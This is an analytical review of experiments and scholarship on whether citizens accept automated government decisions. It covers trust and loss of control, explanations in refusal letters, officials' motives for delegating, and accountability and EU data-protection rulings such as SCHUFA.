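The researchers expected a pattern they call "failure by success", in which governments adopt AI because it is quick and cheap, and people approve at first. As its use spreads, the three risks would grow and more people would learn about them, until the loss of trust and control outweighed the early gains.

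### The UK experiment

The researchers recruited 1,201 people through Prolific, an online panel, with quotas to match the UK population in sex, age and political affiliation. They excluded three who failed both attention checks, which left 1,198. Each respondent read three short descriptions in random order, one each on tax returns, welfare applications and bail. The button to continue stayed locked for 30 seconds so that nobody could skip ahead.

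For each topic, the computer picked one of five versions at random. In one version, officials or judges did the work. In another, an AI system did all or part of it, with benefits such as faster refunds, lower costs and more consistent decisions. The other three repeated the benefits and added a paragraph on one of the risks. The paper mentions four versions at one point, but it lists five and reports the number of answers for each.

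After each description, respondents rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7. The averages combine all three topics.

| What respondents read about | Trust in government | Felt loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Officials or judges doing the work | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI and its benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| Benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
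| Benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits raised people's trust in the government by half a point, but it also raised their sense of lost control by about a third of a point. Adding any one of the risks reversed the gain in trust. People who also read about a risk trusted the government about one point less than those who read only about the benefits, and their sense of lost control was about 0.9 points higher.

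The researchers also asked whether the state should use more AI, less AI, or about as much as now. After a description of human decision-making, 45.4 per cent of answers favoured more AI, compared with 23 per cent after the benefits alone. After the risk paragraphs, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of answers favoured less AI.

The paper gives the same figure, 45.4 per cent, for the share of people who wanted more AI and the share who felt a lack of control after reading about officials. One of the two could be a copying error, although both are plausible. The paper's separate models for the three topics imply that about 44 per cent wanted more AI on average, from 32 per cent for bail to 55 per cent for welfare. The average for loss of control was 4.14, just above the middle of the scale, so a little under half of the answers could well be above it. After reading the paragraph on dependency,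 81.6 per cent of people felt a lack of control.

### What the answers measure

The researchers call the question about more or less AI a measure of delegation preference, but it is closer to what König calls societal acceptance, because it concerns how much AI the state should use. Most of the other questions are also about the country, such as whether the government makes quick and good decisions. Only one, about decisions "that affect my life", concerns something close to a respondent's own case, and the researchers averaged it with a question about losing control over the government's important decisions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether someone like Ingrid, the freelance translator, would accept a machine's decision about her own claim.

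People had just imagined a country that already used AI to process every tax return or welfare application, and someone who was happy with that had no reason to ask for more. The drop from 45.4 to 23 per cent therefore doesn't show that people liked AI less after reading about its benefits. The researchers interpret it this way too.

Trust rose partly because AI was compared with unflattering descriptions of human work. These mention tedious work, mistakes and late refunds for tax officials, waits of four to six weeks for welfare applicants, and fatigue and bias among judges deciding on bail. Respondents who read about AI did not see these descriptions. The gain was largest for welfare, at 0.67 points, perhaps because the description of human work there also mentions hardship for people in urgent need. Against this baseline, the risks also lowered trust less. Trust was only 0.24 points lower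 after the welfare text on dependency and 0.20 points lower after the one on contestability, and both differences could be due to chance.

The researchers go further than their data when they conclude that even the best uses of AI inherently erode the feeling of control. None of the descriptions combined the benefits with a safeguard, such as experienced staff who could take over or a quick review by an official. For welfare, felt loss of control rose by 0.23 points after people read about the benefits alone, but the margin of error just includes zero.

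The experiment also cannot establish which risk people mind most. The three risk paragraphs had nearly the same effects, and their contents overlap. In the tax version, for example, the paragraph on contestability also describes extensive staff cuts, which could equally make people worry about dependency. In a pre-test with 301 other people, agreement that one could effectively challenge a state decision fell by 0.90 points after the text on contestability, but also by 0.80 after the one on assessability and 0.69 after the one on dependency. A government could not use these results to predict how people would react if it made its software easier to understand but left the other problems alone.

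### Would success lead to failure?

An obvious objection to the experiment is that respondents read about the risks as facts rather than discovering them themselves. The welfare text on dependency describes a government that has laid off its officials, can no longer find the cause of systematic errors, and is "at the mercy" of its system. People who accepted that description would very likely feel less in control than before.

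Some of the wording also resembles the questions that followed. The tax text on contestability describes decisions made by "an anonymous machine", and respondents then rated whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" make decisions that affect their lives, so a person who simply remembered the text would agree.

The results still have some value despite this objection. Respondents had read about the benefits in the same description and could have decided that fast refunds were worth the risk. Most did not, at least when asked how much AI the state should use. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people mind these failures if they believe they have happened. It does not show how many people would believe this in real life, where a minister would be denying it.

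It is also unclear whether people object to the AI or to bad administration, since human offices can be just as impossible to understand or challenge. The researchers could have tested this by describing a tax office run entirely by people, where nobody gives reasons and objections have no effect. If that had raised the felt loss of control to about 5.4, the cause would be poor government in general. A lower figure would suggest that people mind the same faults more when they come from AI.

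"Failure by success" is a claim about change over time, but the experiment compared different descriptions within a single short survey. The researchers present the risk paragraphs as an approximation of what the public will know later. That approximation holds only if the risks are real and wider use makes people more aware of them. Either condition could fail, because a government could keep its experienced staff, or automation could remain as invisible to most people as it is now.

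One experiment casts some doubt on the idea that people will learn from using AI. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes how Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss" that gave them tasks. Weeks later, they asked the workers about the use of AI in public policy. The experience had little effect on the workers' views, while factual information about the technology could change them significantly. If this also holds for citizens, their views of AI in government might change little after years of quick tax refunds or an unpleasant encounter, and news reports and official inquiries would matter more. That fits the theory's claim that people turn against AI when they learn about its problems, but the timing would depend on when somebody publishes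 them.

However, little is at stake when an AI assigns someone a task. A family that loses its housing subsidy through a software error might judge automated decisions differently than a worker with an AI boss would.

### Officials who delegate

Officials are in the middle of the delegation chain, as agents of the government and principals of the software. Unlike a tenant, a civil servant who can choose whether to pass work to an AI system also delegates in the ordinary sense of the word, so what she wants from the system affects the agency loss. Her goals match her clients' if she delegates to serve them better, but may not if she does it to finish work earlier.

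König and Weißmüller (2025) studied these motives with 300 German civil servants in *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate Empathic Engagement with Clients to Artificial Intelligence*. The task was counselling clients, which normally calls for empathy. An AI system can produce sympathetic sentences and reduce an official's workload, but the sympathy is not authentic, which König and Weißmüller see as a possible threat to the moral integrity of public administration.

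The study used a discrete choice experiment, which is much like a conjoint experiment. It covered efficiency gains, features of the AI system, and the norms of the civil servant's organisation, and produced 3,000 observations, ten per person.

The system's ability to serve clients well clearly had the greatest influence on whether civil servants would delegate. Efficiency gains and organisational norms had smaller effects. König and Weißmüller conclude that delegating counselling has more to do with public service motivation, the wish to serve the public, than with making one's own work easier.

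This is reassuring if the answers reflect what officials would do. But even in an anonymous survey, civil servants may choose the system that helps clients most because they don't want to appear lazy. The ranking also depends on the options offered, since a feature that varies from terrible to excellent will tend to matter more in such experiments than one that varies from good to slightly better. And the motives are hard to separate, because an official who saves an hour on routine conversations may spend it on a client in difficulty.

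The result also reflects only the officials' view of what serves clients well, because nobody asked the clients. An unemployed man might get accurate advice from a machine and still want to talk to a person about losing his job. Well-meaning officials who judge the service by the accuracy of its advice could disappoint him by delegating it.

In *Strategic Considerations and Self-Interest in Bureaucrats’ Preferences for the use of AI*, Hemesath, Hornung and colleagues (2026) expect municipal officials in Germany and Switzerland to judge AI partly by whether it threatens their jobs or exposes them to liability. One of their two experiments tests whether officials reject efficiency gains that come with staff cuts, and whether a heavy workload makes them content with less human accountability. The other experiment is about blame. The researchers argue that officials facing a decision with serious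 consequences and a likely public backlash will want to hand it to an AI system, because it is hard to see how the system reached its result and responsibility is spread more widely. The researchers were still collecting data in April 2026.

If they are right, low assessability would suit officials even though it would be a problem for citizens. The office would have little reason to demand an explanation from its supplier, and monitoring would fail because the office, as the principal, preferred not to know. Principal-agent theory usually assumes instead that the principal wants to monitor but finds it difficult.

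Some evidence from outside government suggests that people hand unpleasant choices to machines. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, ran two experiments in which 5,639 participants faced a real moral decision. Participants delegated it significantly more often when they could pass it to an AI system than when they could pass it to another person. This is surprising because earlier research suggests that people generally prefer humans to AI for moral decisions. The participants were not officials, and avoiding blame is only one possible reason for their choice. But a caseworker who has to cut off a family's benefit is in a somewhat similar position, and might be glad to leave the decision to a system that she would not want deciding about her own family.

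## Do explanations make people accept an automated decision?

A claimant can ask an official why her claim was refused, but when software refuses it, the authority has to decide in advance what to tell her. Many researchers have hoped that a good explanation would make people accept automated decisions, and several experiments now test this.

An authority can publish a system's code, its data or a description of its logic. It can also explain a single decision by giving the affected person the reasons for it. The housing office could post all the code for its rent subsidy system online and still send Ingrid, the freelance translator, a refusal that does not mention her income. Or it could keep the code secret and tell her that her income of 2,060 euros last month put her over the limit.

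### Four kinds of reasons

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) compared four kinds of reasons an authority might give. In one of their invented cases, Ms L works from home and wants a bilingual daycare place within walking distance for her three-year-old daughter. She applies to three nearby centres, and the local authority refuses. Every version of the letter contains the same refusal, but the text after it differs.

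| Kind of reasons | What the letter adds to the refusal |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Placebo | The authority allocates places under the applicable regulations |
| Abstract rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres, so that children get care near home when they need it |
| Causal | The abstract rule, and the fact that the three centres have no free place at present |
| Counterfactual | The abstract rule, and the fact that Ms L could have had an offer if she had considered bilingual centres further away |

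A placebo reason, such as that a decision follows the applicable regulations, is empty because it is true of every lawful decision. The label goes back to a 1978 study in which the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues found that people often let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier when the only reason given was that the stranger had to make copies. An abstract rule gives the criteria but leaves the applicant to work out how they apply to her. A causal reason identifies the fact that led to the refusal, and a counterfactual reason identifies a change that would have led to a different result.

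A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the applicant's data that would have turned a refusal into an approval. There are usually many such changes. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* gives the example of a refused residence permit, which the applicant might have obtained with more money in the bank, with no dependants, or by spending more days in the country each year. A useful counterfactual describes a small change to something the applicant can influence, but somebody still has to choose which one to mention.

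The type of software limits how an authority can truthfully explain a decision. If a program applies fixed rules, the authority can name the condition the applicant failed, but a learned model has no such condition. Developers can approximate a cause by running the model on many slightly altered versions of the applicant's file and fitting a simple formula to the results. The formula estimates how much the applicant's income or address counted. Pamuk warns that the formula is not a replica of the model, since developers decide which parts to represent closely. A counterfactual is easier to produce, because developers only have to alter the inputs until the result changes.

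### 4,250 Germans and three refusals

Henning and Langenbach recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education. Each respondent read three refusal letters in random order: Ms L's, one to an Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne who wanted to move to a reception centre in Hamburg, near his sister, and one to a student who had applied for a master's programme in psychology.

Each respondent got the same kind of reasons in all three letters. Half of the respondents saw letters signed by an official called Meyer, while the other half read that the decision was fully automated and saw no signature. After each letter, they rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how appropriately the authority had treated the applicant. The two ratings correlated so strongly (0.88) that the researchers averaged them.

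| Reasons in the letter | Official decided | Software decided | Human advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.22 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| Placebo | 3.63 | 2.94 | 0.69 |
| Abstract rule | 3.60 | 3.13 | 0.47 |
| Counterfactual | 3.98 | 3.76 | 0.21 |
| Causal | 4.04 | 3.87 | 0.17 |

The averages come from an appendix in which the causal and counterfactual figures for software seem to be swapped. They are switched back here because only then do they match the paper's other results. Small mismatches in the last column are due to rounding.

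Respondents rated the official's decisions as fairer than the software's whatever the letter contained, but reasons about the individual case raised the software's ratings more. After adjusting for the type of case and the respondents' backgrounds, Henning and Langenbach found that causal reasons raised the rating by 1.22 points for software and 0.82 for the official, while counterfactual reasons raised it by 1.10 and 0.74 points. The official's advantage therefore fell from at least 0.47 points to about 0.2.

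The contents of the letter mattered more than who made the decision. An automated refusal that gave a causal reason scored 3.87, well above an official's refusal with no reason and somewhat above one that gave only a rule. An authority that replaced unexplained human refusals with explained automated ones might therefore seem fairer. German law, however, lets authorities issue some automated decisions without the reasons that an official would have to give.

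Even the best-explained automated refusal scored just under 4, the middle of the scale. The kind of reasons given, the decision-maker and respondents' personal characteristics together accounted for only 7 to 12 per cent of the variation in ratings, depending on the case. People rated the same letter very differently, for reasons the experiment did not capture.

### When the explanation fits the case badly

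The effect of reasons differed between the three cases, which the pooled results don't show. For the student, reasons about her own application nearly eliminated the human advantage, reducing it to 0.06 points (causal) and 0.08 (counterfactual). For Ms L, it fell from 0.63 without reasons to 0.26 (causal) and 0.36 (counterfactual), still a clear gap.

Henning and Langenbach also consider the gap closed for the asylum seeker, because the remaining differences of 0.18 and 0.22 points could be due to chance. That seems generous, since these differences are about as large as those pooled across cases, which the researchers treat as a remaining gap, and a single case gives a less precise estimate.

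Causal and counterfactual reasons did about equally well overall, but respondents thought the causal version of Ms L's letter was fairer, perhaps because the counterfactual version made the refusal sound like her own fault. She had asked for a place within walking distance, and in the counterfactual version the authority replied that she should have looked further away. In the causal version, it explained that the centres were full, without blaming anyone.

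Computer scientists often recommend counterfactual explanations because people can act on them. The student could act on hers, which showed that she needed 10 credit points in biological psychology instead of 8. The asylum seeker was told that he could have moved if his wife or young child, rather than his sister, had lived in Hamburg, but he could not act on this. Respondents still rated this version at least as fair as the causal one, so they do not seem to have cared much whether the applicant could use the information. However, they were reading someone else's letter and did not need to act on it themselves.

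All three letters were refusals, which may have favoured counterfactuals. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021), a conjoint study of consumers, found that people generally did not like counterfactual explanations except after bad news, such as a rejected loan application. Parents who are given a daycare place probably don't want an explanation of what would have led to a refusal.

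### Empty reasons

The sentence about "applicable regulations" raised fairness ratings by 0.39 points when an official made the decision and by 0.30 when software did. A causal explanation raised them by a little over twice as much for officials and about four times as much for software.

Placebo reasons did best in the student's case. When an official had signed her letter, the placebo sentence scored as well as a full explanation of her missing credit points, and better than the abstract rule. Henning and Langenbach suspect that the rule was too long, since it was much longer than in the other two cases, but they cannot confirm this with their design.

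Readers may not have found the sentence entirely empty, since it assures them that the authority followed rules and did not act on a whim. Some may also have found the authority more polite for giving any reason at all. The experiment does not separate these possibilities. If the assurance explains the effect, it might add less for software, which people may already assume follows rules. The effect was slightly smaller for software, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

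A housing office could therefore add one sentence to every refusal and seem fairer without giving applicants any information. Henning and Langenbach point out that agencies can benefit from such reduced reasons, which are easy to automate. But Ingrid would not learn from that sentence that the office had counted two clients' payments in one month, so she would not know what to object to. If the letter also made her feel fairly treated, she might not object at all.

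### Visas, welfare fraud and a replication

In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested what would make an automated decision more trustworthy. He separated two parts of transparency. Accessibility is whether outsiders can access the algorithm, and explainability is whether people can learn why it produced a particular result.

In one study, respondents read about either a refused visa application, which involved little discretion, or a suspicion of welfare fraud, which involved considerable discretion. Explainability affected trust more than accessibility did. It also partly affected trust in the human decision-maker, which makes sense if people hold the official responsible for what the software does. But the effects were not robust across the two cases, so the study does not support a general rule that explanations raise trust in an authority's decisions.

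Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, repeated the experiment in China. Explainability again increased trust. Unlike in the original, accessibility also mattered, and the effects were larger where officials had more discretion. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry on *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*.

The finding about explanations has therefore held up in two quite different political systems. It is less clear whether giving people access to the algorithm also helps. Chinese respondents may value access more, for instance because they have fewer other ways to check on an authority, but two studies cannot show whether the country explains the difference in results.

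Explanations may also have a larger effect in cases with discretion because they give people more new information. A traveller who lacks a required document can often guess why an authority refused her visa, while a person flagged by software for possible fraud may not know what she did to trigger the flag.

### Advice from the Dutch police

People in the Netherlands who want to report an online purchase scam to the police can use a tool that assesses their case and advises them whether to file a report. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments with a mock version of this tool, with 717 and 1,005 participants. Within each experiment, all participants received the same advice, with or without an explanation, and then decided whether to file a report.

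The first experiment compared a procedural explanation of how the algorithm reached its advice, a rationale for why it gave that advice in the case at hand, and a combination of both. A rationale might be that the police had listed the web shop as trustworthy, or that the buyer had not waited long enough for the parcel. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the advice. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an earlier summary of the experiments, describes the increase as major and the variation between types of explanation as limited. The second experiment added instructions on how to get the outcome the person wanted, which had a real but small effect on trust.

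Utrecht University's *Increasing trust in the police* describes the first experiment differently from the published article. It reports that the rationale had a substantial effect and the procedural explanation only a small one, whereas the article treats the two as roughly equivalent. The article's account should take precedence, but the disagreement matters because police staff acted on the university's version. At their request, Nieuwenhuizen rewrote the tool's explanations for everyone it advised not to file a report.

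The university also reports that 72 per cent of people who got this advice from the real tool had filed a report anyway, and that a rationale could reduce this to 9.4 per cent. The lower figure comes from the experiment, so the comparison is between people in very different positions. Users of the real tool believed somebody had cheated them out of money, while participants in the experiment had lost no money and gained nothing by filing. Nieuwenhuizen said at the time that the coming months would show whether the effect was as large in practice.

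Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest that people may value the government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains. This would also explain the placebo effect in Germany, but not why reasons about the individual case did much better there than general ones. One difference between the studies is that the Dutch participants could ignore the advice, while Ms L could not ignore a refusal. People may be satisfied with any sensible explanation when they are free to ignore the advice, but may look more closely at the reasons when an authority has turned them down.

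### Is it better to justify decisions than to disclose everything?

In 2020, two researchers argued, on theoretical grounds, for giving the public reasons instead of full transparency. They divided automated decision-making into three phases: officials set the system's goals, programmers build and test the system, and the authority uses it. Full transparency would mean releasing the deliberations from the first two phases, the training data, the source code and records of how officials use the results.

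The researchers found the usual arguments for releasing all this weaker than they look. Officials may behave better when the public is watching, but they may also avoid changing their minds or asking the basic questions about machine learning that most of them need to ask. Published material could help people understand the system, but there would be far too much of it. It could also give citizens a sense of control, though suspicious readers might conclude that the authority was hiding the real code. Openness may seem fair in itself, but it would show people how messy government decisions usually are, and earlier studies had found that openness about decisions sometimes reduced trust.

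A justification is short enough to read, and it gives the grounds for a decision and identifies who is responsible, so a person who disagrees knows where to turn. Officials who will have to defend a decision also have a reason to think it through beforehand. The two researchers would still let auditors and other experts inspect the system. Their claim is only about what the general public needs to regard decisions as legitimate.

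Experiments show that giving people reasons for a decision helps, and in Grimmelikhuijsen's study it helped more than giving them access to the algorithm. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found that showing non-experts the inner workings of an algorithm improved their understanding of it but not their trust. This suggests that publishing an algorithm's workings is unlikely to win over the many people who will never read them.

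There is less support for the claim that openness does harm. Access to the algorithm raised trust in the Chinese replication, and procedural explanations raised it in the Dutch one. But both experiments gave people a few sentences about how a tool works rather than extensive records such as the minutes of every design meeting, so the predicted information overload remains largely untested.

One objection is that officials could invent respectable reasons after the fact. The two researchers reply that even lobbyists in private meetings have to present serious arguments, so a duty to give reasons should still improve decisions. The German results weaken this reply, because if people respond to an empty sentence, officials can gain approval without thinking anything through. Real reasons would gain them more approval, but a respondent cannot tell whether the reasons in a plausible letter are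 real.

Most of these experiments also did not measure perceived legitimacy, the subject of the argument. They measured fairness and trust, which cannot substitute for it. Whether people's belief in the system's legitimacy would be enough is a separate question.

### Trust in a system that is wrong

In Lee and See's terms, trust should match what the system can do, so a good explanation would raise trust in correct advice and lower it in mistaken advice. All participants in each Dutch police experiment got the same advice, so the experiments cannot show whether explanations helped people tell correct advice from mistaken advice. If the tool wrongly advised a real fraud victim not to file a report, the victim would be better off ignoring the advice, and a persuasive explanation would make that less likely.

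*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations of a predictive policing system, which forecasts crime from data. Retired police officers and lay people received the explanations as text, images or both. The combination made the officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions. None of the formats helped people trust the system to the right degree. The study concludes that designers should reconsider relying on explanations to build trust, especially when it is questionable whether the system should be used at all.

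People with experience of a task may give explanations little attention. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found in *'Just like I thought'* that Dutch police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their own professional judgment, and that explanations had no effect. Most people affected by a decision have no such judgment to rely on. Ms L doesn't know how many children applied to the three centres, so she depends on the authority's letter in a way that an experienced official does not. This dependence may be one reason explanations affect citizens more than officials, and it also makes citizens easier to mislead.

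### From one letter to the whole of government

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one decision or one tool. In König's framework, explanation falls mainly under delegation acceptance, though it fits that category only loosely. The German respondents judged refusals that strangers had received, so they did not have to accept a machine's decision about themselves. Their answers also don't show whether they would want more decisions like these across government.

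There is very little direct evidence on whether explanations affect approval of automation across government. The experiments described here report effects on the perceived fairness of particular decisions, trust in a system or an official, and whether people follow advice. In *Trust and transparency in algorithmic governance*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) makes the related criticism that research has concentrated on explaining individual algorithms and opening their code, and has neglected the organisations and institutions that use them.

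An explanation could increase one kind of acceptance and not the other. A clear letter might persuade Ingrid that the office had applied its income limit correctly, but it would not ease Omar's worry for his older neighbours. An explanation can even reduce approval by drawing attention to a rule that people dislike. Someone who learns from the asylum seeker's letter that a sister does not count as close enough family may accept that the software applied the rule correctly but become more opposed to using it on thousands of people.

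*The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen, 2022) discusses two real disputes that fit this picture. One concerned a Dutch system that linked government databases to detect fraud, and the other a British system that sorted visa applications for closer scrutiny. Authorities could explain both systems up to a point, but both still met public opposition. Critics objected to treating whole neighbourhoods as suspect, or to giving some nationalities a faster route, and a better explanation of the software would not have answered those objections. However, De Bruijn and colleagues chose these cases as examples of failure, so the cases cannot show how often explanation succeeds.

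Pamuk offers a reason why explanations of single decisions might miss the point. A government could justify five things about an automated system:

- the decision in an individual case
- the rule or algorithm behind it
- the goal that the system pursues
- how, and how well, developers trained it to pursue that goal
- its effects on society, including who gains and who loses

Counterfactuals and published models address only the first two. Pamuk argues that governments should focus on justifying the other three, in terms the public can understand and dispute.

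Pamuk also sees a hidden drawback in counterfactual explanations, using the example of software that estimates the risk to children at home. If the software advised parents to move house or start mental health treatment to keep their child, they would learn how to change the outcome but would have little choice except to obey a system whose reasoning they could not examine. The explanation would also present the problem as theirs and leave the system itself out of the discussion. Pamuk's argument is about power and includes no data on public opinion. Nobody has shown that justifying a whole system to the public would make people more willing to accept wider use of such systems, and a frank account of who loses could well have the opposite effect.

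Some governments publish information about many systems in public lists called algorithm registers. According to Nieuwenhuizen's *Algorithm Registers* (2025), scholars disagree about the value of these registers. Some claim that governments list only politically harmless algorithms and provide little that would help anyone hold them to account, while others are more optimistic. A register could still affect acceptance indirectly. According to Utrecht University's *Algorithmic transparency in government*, which summarizes Nieuwenhuizen's doctoral research, organisations that have to reveal how they use algorithms often improve them. People might then come to trust the better systems without looking at the register.

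Henning and Langenbach collected data that could provide some of the missing evidence, but their paper does not report the comparison needed. At the end of their survey, they asked respondents how willing they were to trust algorithms with important decisions and how strongly they believed that algorithms can discriminate. Because they had randomly assigned the letters each person read, they could compare these answers across the groups. If people who had read causal reasons were more willing to trust algorithms in general, the explanations would have changed more than their view of the three refusals.

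## Who answers for an automated decision, and does accountability raise acceptance?

Ingrid, the freelance translator, can learn from a well-written letter why the housing office refused her rent subsidy. But without accountability, nobody has to defend the refusal to her, and the office risks no consequences if its reasons are bad. It is hard to establish whether accountability would also make people more willing to accept automated decisions, because few experiments vary accountability itself.

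### Actor and forum

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor can be an official or an agency, and the forum can be a court, an auditor, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

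This definition excludes much of what governments call accountability. Publishing a program's code does not qualify, because no particular forum has to examine it. Nor does consulting tenants before buying the program, because accountability concerns past conduct. The definition does cover many consequences besides fines. An official may lose a promotion or have to explain herself on television, and a court may overturn the decision. Consequences have to be possible, even if they seldom follow. In many countries an ombudsman cannot punish anyone, but Bovens still counts the office as a forum because a parliament can act on its findings.

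Public bodies usually answer to several forums with different standards. The office could satisfy an auditor that the software was worth its price and still lose in court if refusing Ingrid was unlawful.

### Supplier, office and caseworker

Suppose the housing office buys a fraud-scoring program from a supplier. The program flags Ingrid because two clients paid her in the same month, and a caseworker suspends her subsidy. The supplier, the housing office and the caseworker all contributed to the suspension, and each is accountable in a different way.

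| | Caseworker | Housing office | Software supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has to explain the suspension to Ingrid | Yes, for the office | Yes | Usually not |
| Knows how the score came about | Barely | In outline | Better than the others |
| Forum | Her manager | Courts, auditors, an ombudsman, elected politicians | The office, as far as the contract allows |
| Possible consequences | Discipline | Overturned decisions, costs, bad publicity | Penalties, loss of the contract |

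The caseworker has to explain a score she did not make, while the supplier, which knows most about it, has no duty to explain it to Ingrid. Bovens calls the general difficulty the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a policy that an outsider cannot tell who did what.

Courts often avoid this problem by holding the organisation responsible as a whole. Parliaments tend to hold the minister responsible, who can then question subordinates. A forum could in theory punish any member of the organisation for what it did collectively, but few people would think that fair. Judging each person by her own contribution is the fairest method, but it needs the most evidence. None of these methods works well for a supplier. A minister can give orders to caseworkers but not to the supplier's engineers, and a court that overturns the suspension corrects the office's decision without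 examining how the supplier built the model.

A program cannot be held accountable for its decisions. Busuioc (2020) argues in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* that responsibility stays with the people who build, buy and use such systems, and looks for gaps in three phases of accountability: information, explanation and consequences. Information may be missing because the supplier treats the model as a trade secret or the model is too complex for anyone to follow. Without that information, the public office using the system can't give a real explanation, and without an explanation, the person affected can't show what went wrong or get it corrected.

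An American criminal case shows that an accountability forum can lack the information it needs. A Wisconsin judge referred to a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing a man to six years in prison and five years of extended supervision. The company that made COMPAS kept its method secret from the court and the defendant. The Wisconsin Supreme Court nevertheless found that the use of the score had not violated his right to due process. Shortly before that ruling, journalists at ProPublica had reported signs of racial bias in the program. They did not need access to the code, because they compared people's scores with whether those people reoffended. The company disputed the finding, using a different standard of fairness.

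Busuioc points out that engineers who choose between such standards are in effect making policy. Suppose that 10 of 100 employees and 30 of 100 freelancers have errors in their subsidy claims. In both groups, the program flags 80 per cent of the claims with errors and 10 per cent of the correct ones. It therefore flags 8 wrong and 9 correct claims from employees, and 24 wrong and 7 correct claims from freelancers. Correct claims are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, which seems fair. But 77 per cent of the flagged claims from freelancers contain errors, compared with only 47 per cent of those from employees, which seems unfair to employees. As long as the groups differ in this way and the program makes mistakes, nobody can make all these rates equal. Somebody has to choose which rates to equalize, and if the office doesn't know that a choice was made, no forum will ask it to justify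 that choice.

Busuioc would divide responsibility between managers and caseworkers. Managers would have to buy systems that their staff can understand and outsiders can test, and caseworkers who rely on a system would have to know broadly how it works and how it is likely to fail. For high-stakes decisions, Busuioc would rule out both secret models and models that nobody can interpret. This may reduce accuracy less than one would expect, since researchers have matched the performance of COMPAS, which uses 137 variables, with models that use two or three.

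That standard is sensible for managers but hard for caseworkers to meet, since they rarely choose the software and may have no time to study it.

### Officials who rely on a system they don't control

In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) explain why it may be unfair to blame the caseworker. In ideal delegation, an official sets the goals, the system serves those goals, and the official understands how relying on the system affects her own judgment. Real delegation falls short of this ideal through distributed responsibility, induced acceptance and acceptance through ignorance. "Acceptance" here means an official's reliance on a system, not public approval.

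Their example of distributed responsibility is a personnel officer who uses software to rate job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it for every vacancy, give her little time and train her badly. If the ratings are unfair, a forum would have trouble deciding whom to hold responsible, and therefore whom to sanction, because she made the decision but her managers created the conditions for it.

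In induced acceptance, the user goes along with a system even though others have built in goals that conflict with her own, because avoiding it would be too burdensome. A caseworker might want to assess claims carefully but have only a program designed to close files quickly. Acceptance through ignorance occurs when the user doesn't understand what the system can do. The personnel officer may sincerely explain that the ratings were the best tool she had, unaware that the software was unsuitable for that vacancy, but no reasonable forum should be satisfied with that answer.

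The right to an explanation may also place the duty to explain on the wrong party. A rejected job applicant may be entitled to an explanation from the personnel department, but not from the manager who imposed the software or the company that designed it.

Loi and Spielkamp think auditors could fill part of this gap. An auditor needs the right to ask specific questions and get truthful answers, but the power to punish can remain with a court. This would help Ingrid, because an auditor can ask the supplier questions that she cannot. However, after comparing 16 sets of guidelines on AI in the public sector, they concluded that the debate needed more clarity about what entitles auditors to answers and what their audits are for.

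### Data protection law and two credit scores

The best-known rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorizes.

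Public authorities mostly rely on Article 22's exception for decisions authorized by law. A bank that relies on a contract or consent must let the customer demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. When a statute authorizes the decision, Article 22 requires suitable safeguards but leaves legislators to define them. What Ingrid can demand from a fully automated housing office therefore depends largely on her country's law.

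Article 22 is also limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Busuioc observes that most algorithms in government are used to advise officials, so the decisions fall outside these protections. This is less true of the largely automated Danish programmes that Roehl and Crompvoets studied, but an authority could still try to avoid Article 22 by adding an official's signature to an automated decision.

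The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. Otherwise, much as with the housing office and its supplier, the duty to explain would have fallen on the bank, which lacked the information, rather than on SCHUFA, which had it.

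The ruling concerned a private lender, but its reasoning should also apply to a fraud score that caseworkers nearly always follow. Ingrid would first have to show that caseworkers nearly always follow the score. An individual can hardly prove how much weight officials give a score across thousands of files, but an auditor could.

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be sufficient, but it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have changed the result (a counterfactual explanation). A company that claims a trade secret must show the material to a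 court or data protection authority, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know.

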